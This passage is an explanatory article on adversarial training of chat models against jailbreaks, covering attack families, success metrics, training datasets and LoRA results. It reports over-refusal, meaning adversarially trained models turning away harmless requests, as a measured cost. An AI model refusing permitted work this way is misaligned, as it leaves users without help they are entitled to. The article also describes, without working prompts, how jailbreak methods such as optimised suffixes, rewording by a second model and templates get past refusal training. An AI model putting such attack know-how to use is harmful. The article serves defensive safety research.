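# Adversarial training of chat models against jailbreak attacks: data splits, held-out attacks and the limits of generalisation

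## What is a jailbreak, and what does it mean to train against one?

A jailbreak attack words or alters a harmful request so that a chat model complies despite being trained to refuse. Adversarial training is one defence. Developers collect or generate requests that get past a model's safety training, pair each with the response the model should have given, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Researchers have used adversarial training in image recognition since 2014 and later adapted it for language models. It changes the model itself, unlike the filters that many companies use to screen a model's inputs and outputs.

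### How a chat model learns to refuse

Refusal comes late in a model's training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it on a mixture of harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i; \theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j; \theta)$$

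Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x_h$ is a harmful request, $y_r$ is the refusal paired with it, $x_b$ is a harmless request and $y_a$ is its answer. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the target response a low probability. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. A higher $\alpha$ makes the model harder to attack but less reliable on other requests.

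According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, training on a mixture with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The 95% figure is for toxic prompts in general, not prompts built to defeat the training.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised examples with two other approaches, training on written-out safety reasoning and preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. No method achieved all three of the paper's goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that a small edit can correct. The target response also need not be a flat refusal. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to training that aims for the most helpful answer within safety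 limits (*From hard refusals to safe-completions*). Academic work on adversarial training mostly still uses refusal as the target.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) treats a prompt as carrying two signals, its meaning and its surface wording, and proposes that safety training ties refusal partly to the wording. The paper uses this to explain why models refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. It plausibly also explains why rewording a harmful request can get past safety training, since an attacker who keeps the meaning but changes the wording removes part of what triggers the refusal. This can't explain every jailbreak, though, because some attacks keep the original request word for word and only add to it.

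### The behaviour and the attack

A jailbreak prompt combines a behaviour with an attack. The *behaviour* is the underlying harmful request, stated plainly, such as "write a program that secretly records keystrokes". The *attack* is what someone does to that request to get the model to comply. Applying an attack to a behaviour produces an *attack-augmented prompt*, so applying each of 6 attacks to each of 100 behaviours produces a grid of 600 prompts.

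The distinction between request and disguise matters because a model might learn about only one of them. It might learn to refuse the keystroke program however anyone asks for it, but learn nothing about the disguises. Or it might learn to refuse prompts that use a particular disguise, whatever the topic. A single success rate on a set of jailbreak prompts doesn't show which of these the model has learned.

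Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a widely used test that separates behaviours from attacks. They wrote 510 behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and treated every rephrasing as part of an attack, never as a new behaviour. By the same rule, they counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, a large and popular earlier set of prompts.

### Attack families

Attacks that work in the same way form a family. Most of the descriptions below follow Mazeika and colleagues. The descriptions of encoding and translation attacks draw on *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a later benchmark, and those of many-example and multi-turn attacks draw on *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024).

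| Family | What the attacker does | Named methods |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | Uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of tokens that, added after the request, makes a compliant opening likely | GCG |
| Persuasive rewording | Recasts the request with strategies of human persuasion | PAP |
| Rewriting by another model | Has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly, guided by the target's replies | PAIR; TAP, which explores a tree of rewrites and prunes the weak branches |
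| Templates | Drops the request into a ready-made scenario | Human-written jailbreaks; AutoDAN, which evolves them with a genetic algorithm |
| Encoding and translation | Puts the request into a cipher, or into a language with little safety training data | Cipher, MultiLingual |
| Many-example prompts | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Many-shot jailbreaking |
| Multi-turn conversations | Approaches the forbidden topic gradually over several messages | Crescendo |

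The families differ in the access and computing time they require. GCG needs access to the model's weights, and in early 2024 it took about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model. PAIR needs only the ability to send messages and read replies. Developers who want training examples face the same requirements, which is one reason some families appear in training sets far more often than others.

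Resistance to one family of attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to another. Vicuna 13B, an open chat model from 2023, complied with 13.5% of HarmBench's standard behaviours when Mazeika and colleagues stated them plainly. Compliance rose only to 16.1% under persuasive rewording, but to 59.0% under PAIR, 71.4% under TAP and 87.0% under GCG. Models differ in which attacks they are weak against, but every model they tested did poorly against at least one. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five families of attack on seven open models from five developers. Attacks that obscure the request had the highest success rate overall and worked at least some of the time on every model.

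Attack families can overlap. Peng and colleagues made new variants of known attacks by combining them, for instance by encoding each message of a multi-turn conversation. Any claim that a model resists "unseen" attacks depends on whether such a combination counts as a new attack or as two old ones.

### Measuring success and its price

The standard measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacked requests that a judge rules the model answered harmfully. For $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ aimed at a behaviour $y$,

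$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's response and $c$ is the *judge*, a function that returns 1 if the response carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Researchers usually average this over all the behaviours in a test.

The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple search for refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a model as the judge and told it to count a clear attempt as a success even if, for example, the resulting code has errors, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. Xue and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases instead. These choices, and the errors they bring, can change which model looks safest.

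A real attacker does not stop after one method. *MIXAT* (2025) therefore proposed the *at-least-one ASR*, the share of behaviours for which any attack in the test suite succeeds. With $M$ behaviours and $K$ attacks,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{at least one}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_{k=1,\dots,K} s_{jk}$$

where $s_{jk}$ is 1 if attack $k$ succeeds on behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone tests a model on ten behaviours with four attacks, and the judge finds these successes:

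| Attack | Behaviours on which it succeeds | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 1, 2 | 20% |
| Persuasive rewording | 2, 3 | 20% |
| Rewriting by another model | 4, 5 | 20% |
| Encoding | 6, 7 | 20% |
| **At least one of the four** | **1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7** | **70%** |

No single attack succeeds on more than 20% of the behaviours, but an attacker who tries all four succeeds on 70%. If every attack had succeeded only on behaviours 1 and 2, the individual rates would still be 20%, but the combined rate would be 20% too. The individual rates therefore can't distinguish a model that can be jailbroken on 70% of the behaviours from one that can be jailbroken on only 20%.

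*MIXAT* gives a real example of this in its results for a public version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through latent adversarial training, a method that disturbs the model's internal activations during training. Across seven kinds of test, including the plain request, no ASR exceeded 25% and the average was about 11%, but the at-least-one ASR was 40%. This metric can rise but not fall as testers add attacks, so two figures are comparable only when they come from the same suite.

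A model that refuses everything would score zero on both measures. Testers therefore also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. One test for this is XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests. The version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training had a lower ASR than the original, but it scored only 63.6% for compliance on XSTest, compared with 98.0% for the original.

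### From image classifiers to chat models

In image recognition, an attack is a change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found a way to make such images with little computation. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error, then changed every pixel by the same small amount in that direction, in one step. Their network misread 89.4% of the handwritten digits they altered this way. They then trained it on clean and altered images with equal weight, making new alterations against the current network throughout training. The error rate on altered images fell to 17.9%.

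Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the practice its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \Big]$$

The pair $(x, y)$ is an image and its correct label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over such pairs. The change to the image is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. $L$ is the loss, which is high when the network with parameters $\theta$ gets the label wrong. The attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of this worst-case loss as low as possible (the outer minimum).

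If the loss in the formula is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack works, including ones that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee depends on finding the worst case. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on the one-step attack with large allowed changes overfitted to it and showed no resistance to a stronger attack that takes many small steps, although both attacks drew on the same set $\mathcal{S}$. Training on the many-step attack gave much broader protection. Against the strongest attack they tried, accuracy was above 89% on handwritten digits and about 46% on a harder set of colour photographs.

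For a chat model, $x$ becomes a harmful request and the inner maximum becomes a search for the most effective jailbreak. The correct label has no direct counterpart. An image attack has to leave the picture looking the same, but a jailbreak can be any text that elicits harmful content. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the aim as safe output whatever the prompt. Training typically lowers the probability of the harmful response and raises that of a refusal.

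Nobody can write down $\mathcal{S}$, the set of all the ways to ask for something, so trainers have to choose part of it, such as persuasive rewordings, suffixes up to a certain length, or small shifts in the vectors that represent words inside the model. Any assurance the formula offers covers only the chosen part.

### Fixed attacks and attacks made during training

The simplest approach is to run the inner search once, before training. This produces a *static attack set*, a collection of attack-augmented prompts that developers do not update as the model changes. They can reuse it across models and fine-tune on it as on any other dataset, for example with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. The drawback is that the worst case in the formula depends on $\theta$, which changes during training. Prompts that worked on the original model may stop working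 partway through training, and the set is not updated to test for new weaknesses.

The alternative is to generate attacks during training, against the current version of the model. Mazeika and colleagues did this with GCG, keeping a pool of 180 prompts and repeatedly improving some of them before each model update. Training took 16 hours on eight high-end GPUs, which was a lot of compute for a model of 7 billion parameters.

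*MIXAT* trains on persuasive rewordings and adds small worst-case shifts to their internal vectors, which it recomputes as training proceeds. In a direct comparison on Zephyr 7B, generating every attack in advance on the original model doubled the at-least-one ASR, from 12.5% to 25%. On Llama 3 8B, the same change raised it from 25% to 52.5%. The standard test used 40 behaviours, so these increases amount to five and eleven behaviours respectively. ASR rose on both models, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

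Even fresh attacks usually come from the families the trainer thought to include, so they don't establish whether the model will resist other kinds. Hu and colleagues point out that adversarially trained models can resist an elaborate optimised prompt and still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. A developer can only train on attacks that someone has already found or can generate, and attackers can use others.

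## How is a training set of attacked requests and safe responses built?

Building a training set of prompts and target responses usually involves choosing behaviours, applying attacks to them, keeping the attacked prompts that work, choosing a response for each, adding harmless requests and removing near-duplicates. Some projects skip some of these steps. The example used below is a request from the privacy category for someone's sensitive personal information.

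The standard public source is WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts and responses that Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) published with *WildTeaming at Scale*. Two smaller sources are HarmBench and SafeEdit. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeEdit to test methods that make a model safer by changing a few chosen weights, but the dataset also works for ordinary fine-tuning.

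### Choosing the behaviours

Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's behaviours by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' acceptable-use policies. They removed or altered requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as writing encryption functions. This filtering probably matters even more in training data than in a test, since a model trained to refuse such requests will turn away people it should help.

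Writing requests by hand is slow, so larger sets rely on a language model. For SafeEdit, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, 540 in all. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write prompts from five hand-picked examples for each of 13 risk categories. They then removed prompts with overlapping wording and those a classifier judged harmless, which left 50,050.

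HarmBench is mainly a test, and its rules forbid tuning a defence on the test behaviours or close equivalents. Mazeika and colleagues made a separate set of HarmBench-style requests for adversarial training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used this set, as did *MIXAT*. Each entry pairs a request with the harmful response that training should make less likely.

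### Applying the attacks

The simplest way to disguise a request is to put it in a template. Wang and colleagues collected 48 templates from websites, research papers and their own writing. They used 15 of them for training, so the privacy request would become 15 prompts. With 30 training questions in each of nine categories, there are 30 × 9 × 15 = 4,050 training prompts. The validation and test sets, with 2,700 and 1,350 prompts, use other questions and templates.

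The training data are less varied than 4,050 examples might sound, because they combine only 270 questions with 15 templates. Attack types are also unevenly represented: 38 of the 48 templates rely on pretending, for instance by setting up a role or a research scenario, and none uses an optimised suffix.

For WildJailbreak, Jiang and colleagues wanted disguises that people actually use. They treated a jailbreak prompt as a combination of *tactics*, such as a fictional setting, a content warning or a demand for a particular format, and collected the tactics from two public logs of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat:

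1. They took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful.
2. They gave the users' prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful response.
3. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics by hand.
4. GPT-4 went through the whole collection, extracted the plain request behind each prompt and listed the tactics in it, including new ones. This gave about 105,000 instances.
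5. They grouped instances with similar definitions, which left about 5,700 distinct tactics.

The same analysis found 162 distinct tactics in 400 prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the request, and 66 in 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older safety dataset. Those samples are far smaller than the 16,850 users' prompts, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. The number of tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison, at 6.3 for the users' prompts, 4.6 for PAIR and 1.8 for HH-RLHF.

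GPT-4 or Mixtral 8×7B created the training prompts by rewriting each plain request with two to seven tactics drawn at random from the 500 most common groups. For example, the privacy request might become part of a story, with instructions about the format of the answer. One classifier then removed prompts that had drifted off topic, and another removed those that were no longer harmful. The finished set has 82,728 attacked harmful prompts, an average of fewer than two for each plain request.

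### Keeping the prompts that work

A model learns little from a prompt it already refuses, so many developers first try each attacked prompt on the model they are about to train. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, kept a prompt only if the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version. Suppose the model refuses the plain privacy request but answers two of its four disguised versions. Only those two go into the training set. If the model had answered the plain request too, all four would be dropped.

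One trial per prompt is a rough test, because a chat model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, drew 64 responses from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 attacked prompts from WildJailbreak. The model never gave a harmful response to 2,607 of them, always did to 5, and sometimes did to the other 2,388, which became the training pool. More than half of this ready-made sample was therefore of little use as attack data for that model. Filtering removes such prompts, but the resulting set is specific to one model, so a developer has to repeat the filtering for the next.

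### Choosing the response

The simplest target is a fixed refusal, because nobody has to generate or check individual responses. Xhonneux and colleagues and *MIXAT* both paired every harmful prompt with the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that." The model may overfit to that sentence, and *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by picking each target at random from 20 differently worded refusals.

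*Refuse without Refusal* tested the form of the response directly. The experiment fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the responses to the harmful ones. These were a bare refusal, a refusal followed by an explanation, or the explanation alone. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Response to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful compliance, average of four jailbreak-style tests |
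|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 48% | 25% |
| Refusal and explanation | 39% | 21% |
| Explanation alone | 71% | 20% |

Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. With the explanation alone, Llama's compliance rose from 2% to 6% on one set of plain harmful requests. The training data were general safety examples, not jailbreaks, so the effect sizes may differ in adversarial training. Still, bare refusals, the most common training target in this literature, gave the worst results on the jailbreak-style tests for both models, which is a reason to doubt their use.

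A second option is to have another, usually stronger, model write the refusals. For WildJailbreak, GPT-3.5 refused each plain request as helpfully as possible, for example by suggesting a lawful alternative. Jiang and colleagues then paired the same response with the disguised versions of the request. For SafeEdit, GPT-4 wrote refusals that began with a set apology and then gave a reason. Wang and colleagues checked the responses with a classifier that was about 97% accurate and corrected the unsafe ones by hand. They also stored an unsafe response to each prompt, which preference optimisation requires.

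Researchers can use existing pairs of attacked requests and safe responses as they are. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained low-rank adapters on 4,000 of SafeEdit's pairs. In another experiment, they divided SafeEdit's 15 training attacks into three groups and added one group per round, as a developer would when new attacks appear.

Irpan and colleagues describe two ways stored responses go out of date. First, the developer's policy may change, so that the responses train the model to follow the old one. OpenAI's switch to safe completions with GPT-5, for example, would make plain refusals written for o3 out of date. Second, the model that wrote the responses may be weaker than the one being trained, which could then pick up the weaker model's faults.

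The remaining option is for the model to write its own target responses. However, a model that is easy to jailbreak produces few good refusals when given only the harmful prompts. *ThinkSafe* (2026) therefore generates the responses with an added instruction to refuse, then keeps those that a separate safety classifier accepts.

This filter can discard the most useful examples. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, applied a similar method to about 40,000 requests for political manipulation. After one attempt per prompt, Qwen3-8B had failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.88% of them, and these may well be the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions cut the share to 0.20%.

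Gupta and colleagues avoided the extra instruction. All but 5 of the 5,000 prompts in their pool had failed to jailbreak the model at least once in 64 tries, so they used a safe response from one of those failed tries as the target. The other 5 prompts succeeded every time and so had no safe response to use.

### Consistency training

Irpan and colleagues took the target from the model's answer to the undisguised request. They call the general approach *consistency training*, because it teaches the model to behave the same way with and without the disguise. The main version works on the text of the response. For a plain request $x$ and an attacked version $x'$, it minimises

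$$-\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model's parameters before this training and $\theta$ is the parameters being trained. The original model answers $x$, and training raises the probability of the same answer $y$ to $x'$. In the example, the model first writes a refusal to the plain privacy request. It then learns to give that refusal, word for word, to the two disguised versions that got past it. WildJailbreak's pairs have the same structure, except that GPT-3.5 wrote the refusal.

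The method can only extend the model's existing behaviour to disguised requests. If the model had answered the plain privacy request, training would have taught it to answer the disguised versions too, so the filter drops such cases.

The harmful requests came from HarmBench. The attacks included role-play, added prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of harmless requests with the harmful one hidden among them. After filtering, each model had between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily it refused before training, and trained on them once.

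To test whether fresh responses matter, Irpan and colleagues also trained on responses from the previous generation of model: Gemma 2 for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured ASR on attacked requests from ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, two sets of harmful prompts. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak that look like jailbreaks.

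| Model | Source of responses | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | No training | 54.4% | 39.2% | 69.8% | 95.2% |
| | Itself | 2.1% | 16.8% | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | No training | 71.3% | 44.4% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| | Itself | 3.5% | 17.4% | 72.1% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No training | 88.8% | 51.4% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
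| | Older model | 3.9% | 18.7% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| | Itself | 33.7% | 20.3% | 86.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No training | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | Older model | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| | Itself | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| | Older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| | Itself | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

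About a thousand examples were enough to cut the attack success rate (ASR) sharply on every model. The case for using fresh responses is weaker. On both Gemma 3 models, the older model's responses gave lower ASR but more over-refusal. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, fresh responses gave lower ASR but more over-refusal. Neither source is plainly better, and the over-refusal tests are small, with 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak.

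Models trained on their own responses scored slightly higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than models trained on an older model's responses. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for the two Gemma 3 models and 0.5 for Gemini. It may have been small because the older model was only one generation behind. In a parallel experiment on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, the outdated responses came from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on them cut Gemini's MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%.

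Irpan and colleagues also trained the model to match its internal activations on the two prompts, without using target text. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 38.1%, compared with 5.7% for training on the response, but the model answered 88.3% of the harmless prompts instead of 75.5%. They also tried preference optimisation, with the model's own jailbroken answer as the response to avoid. On Gemini, this reduced ASR about as much as ordinary consistency training, but the model answered even fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (63.8%).

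The over-refusal in these results is probably worse than it would be in practice, because the training data contained no harmless requests, which developers normally include. The test also combined attacks from the training set and new ones into a single figure, so we can't tell how much of the protection extends to unfamiliar attacks.

### Adding harmless requests and removing duplicates

WildJailbreak has harmless counterparts for both its plain and its attacked prompts. Here the privacy example gets a harmless relative, a question about the private life of a fictional character:

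| Type of prompt | Number | Example from the privacy category | Response to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | Request for a person's sensitive information | Refusal |
| Attacked harmful | 82,728 | The same request in disguise | The same refusal |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | Question about a fictional character's private life | Helpful answer |
| Harmless in the style of an attack | 78,706 | The fictional question in a similar disguise | Helpful answer |

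The harmless prompts keep the model from refusing everything that looks dangerous or oddly framed. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a set needs both plain and attacked prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak:

| Safety data added | ASR, plain HarmBench requests | ASR, attacked WildJailbreak requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% |
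| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% |
| Attacked prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% |

Training on plain requests gave little protection against disguised ones, and training on disguised requests still left a sizeable gap in refusals of plain ones. The attacked test prompts used the same pool of tactics as the training data, so the 1.7% was measured only on familiar kinds of disguise.

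Jiang and colleagues needed up to 60,000 safety examples, mixed with 150,000 general ones, to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time. Irpan and colleagues used only about a thousand examples for consistency training, but their models already refused the plain requests, while Jiang and colleagues started with a model that had no refusal training.

The source of the responses to harmless prompts can also affect how often a model refuses safe requests. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside source with Qwen3-8B's own, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but harmful responses rose modestly. Jiang and colleagues found that the general instruction data they mixed in included responses that refused a harmful request and then complied anyway, so they removed every response with refusal wording before adding WildJailbreak.

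Duplicates are hard to avoid when language models write the prompts, because these models reuse the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues removed some of the attacked prompts with common openings, such as those that tell the model to imagine something. If several versions of the privacy request began this way, a developer would keep only some of them. Otherwise the model being trained might learn to refuse any request that starts with that phrase. Near-copies that appear in both the training and test data also make the model look more resistant than it is.

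## How is the model fine-tuned with low-rank adapters?

*Full fine-tuning* on attacked requests and safe responses adjusts every weight in the model. This takes a lot of memory and can damage abilities unrelated to safety. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer weights, and much of the research on safety tuning uses it.

### The low-rank update

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA takes an original matrix $W_0$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

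$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ is an $m \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times n$ matrix, where $r$ is the *rank*. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, while $W_0$ stays frozen. The developer also sets a constant $\alpha$, and the ratio $\alpha/r$ scales the update.

At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column. For an input $x$, the product $Ax$ is one number, which measures how far $x$ points in the direction given by $A$. The adapter multiplies $B$ by this number and adds the result to the output. A refusal adapter might respond to a feature that attacked requests share and push the output towards a refusal. Rank 16 allows sixteen such pairs of directions.

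An adapter has $r(m+n)$ trainable parameters, compared with $mn$ for full fine-tuning. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training fewer parameters also saves memory, because common optimisers store extra numbers for each parameter they train.

Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. As Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Rate Matters*, developers can add the finished update to $W_0$, so the model keeps its original size and speed. They can also store the adapter separately and load it when needed.

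### The training loss

For an attacked request $x$ and a safe response made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A,B) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{A,B}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $A$ and $B$ stand for all the adapters in the model. A response token to which the model gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one at 90% adds only 0.1. The sum leaves out the tokens of the request, because the aim is to change how the model answers a jailbreak, not to teach it to write one.

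A common alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the safe response over a stored unsafe one more strongly than the original model did. LoRA works with either objective because it only restricts which parameters change.

### Choosing the settings

Developers choose the rank, $\alpha$, the matrices that get an adapter, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). These choices were quite different in three papers on safety tuning. Mou and colleagues trained on jailbreak prompts from SafeEdit. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught reasoning models to refuse plain harmful requests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*,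 trained on about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, with responses from OpenAI's o1-mini.

| Paper | Rank | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/r$ | Matrices with adapters | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | 8 | 16 | 2 | Attention and MLP | 0.00001 |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 1 | 16 | 16 | MLP | 0.00005 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | 32 | 2 | All layers | 0.0002 |

The attention matrices move information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) matrices process each token separately. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained for ten epochs, while Zhang and colleagues stopped after two because the loss on held-back examples had levelled off or begun to rise.

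### LoRA against full fine-tuning on jailbreak data

Mou and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, training three chat models on 4,000 SafeEdit jailbreak prompts with supervised fine-tuning or DPO. For each objective, they tried full fine-tuning on the safety data alone, full fine-tuning with 12,000 general examples mixed in, and LoRA on the safety data alone. The table gives the ASR on WildJailbreak's test prompts, judged by Llama Guard 2, and the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

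| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: ASR | MMLU | Mistral 7B: ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 40.1% | 70.4% | 56.7% | 56.8% |
| Supervised, full, safety data | 0.05% | 9.3% | 0.05% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Supervised, full, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 16.3% | 68.8% | 29.4% | 55.5% |
| **Supervised, LoRA, safety data** | **0.45%** | **53.5%** | **7.8%** | **69.5%** | **7.2%** | **53.4%** |
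| DPO, full, safety data | 6.5% | 11.8% | 16.0% | 70.0% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 21.2% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 70.5% | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 11.2% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 70.2% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

Supervised LoRA tuning cut Llama's attack success rate (ASR) from 18.3% to 0.45% and lowered its MMLU score by one point. Its scores on competition mathematics and programming stayed within half a point of the original. Qwen and Mistral remained noticeably vulnerable, with ASRs of 7 to 8%, but these were much lower than after full fine-tuning on mixed data. On Qwen2.5 14B, ASR fell from 29.6% to 6.1%, while the MMLU score fell by about two points and the mathematics score by about four.

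Refusals and badly formatted answers, rather than a large loss of knowledge, probably explain much of the drop in Llama's MMLU score under full fine-tuning, from 54.5% to 9.3%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter, so a model that often gives no letter can score far below chance. They also looked through responses from the fully tuned models and found that they often refused harmless instructions. The fully tuned Llama still solved 66.3% of the programming tasks, compared with 68.6% before training.

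That inspection is the paper's only evidence on over-refusal. Mou and colleagues give no refusal rate for WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The LoRA models' high scores on general tests show that they don't refuse everything. But the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because test questions about mathematics or history rarely look harmful.

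The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to full fine-tuning. Training on the safety data alone drove its ASR almost to zero, which suggests that it ran for longer than necessary. An earlier checkpoint might have matched LoRA's ASR with less damage. Mou and colleagues never tried LoRA with mixed data, so they can't fully separate the effects of the method from those of the data. For full fine-tuning, they varied the mixture from 4,000 to 20,000 general examples and found that each gain in general ability came with a higher ASR.

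DPO was generally the weaker defence. With LoRA, it left the attack success rate at 11% on Llama and 40% on Mistral, compared with 0.45% and 7% for supervised tuning. DPO also changed the weights less than supervised tuning, which is consistent with its smaller safety gains and usually smaller side effects. However, full DPO on safety data alone reduced Mistral's MMLU score to almost nothing.

### Adding new attacks in rounds

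Mou and colleagues compared supervised LoRA tuning with full DPO, using only safety data for both, as they added SafeEdit's 15 attack types in three rounds.

| Model and training | Start: ASR | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MMLU, start | MMLU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised LoRA | 18.3% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 54.5% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full DPO | 18.3% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 8.7% | 54.5% | 44.7% |
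| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised LoRA | 40.1% | 32.6% | 21.7% | 14.6% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full DPO | 40.1% | 33.5% | 22.9% | 21.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |

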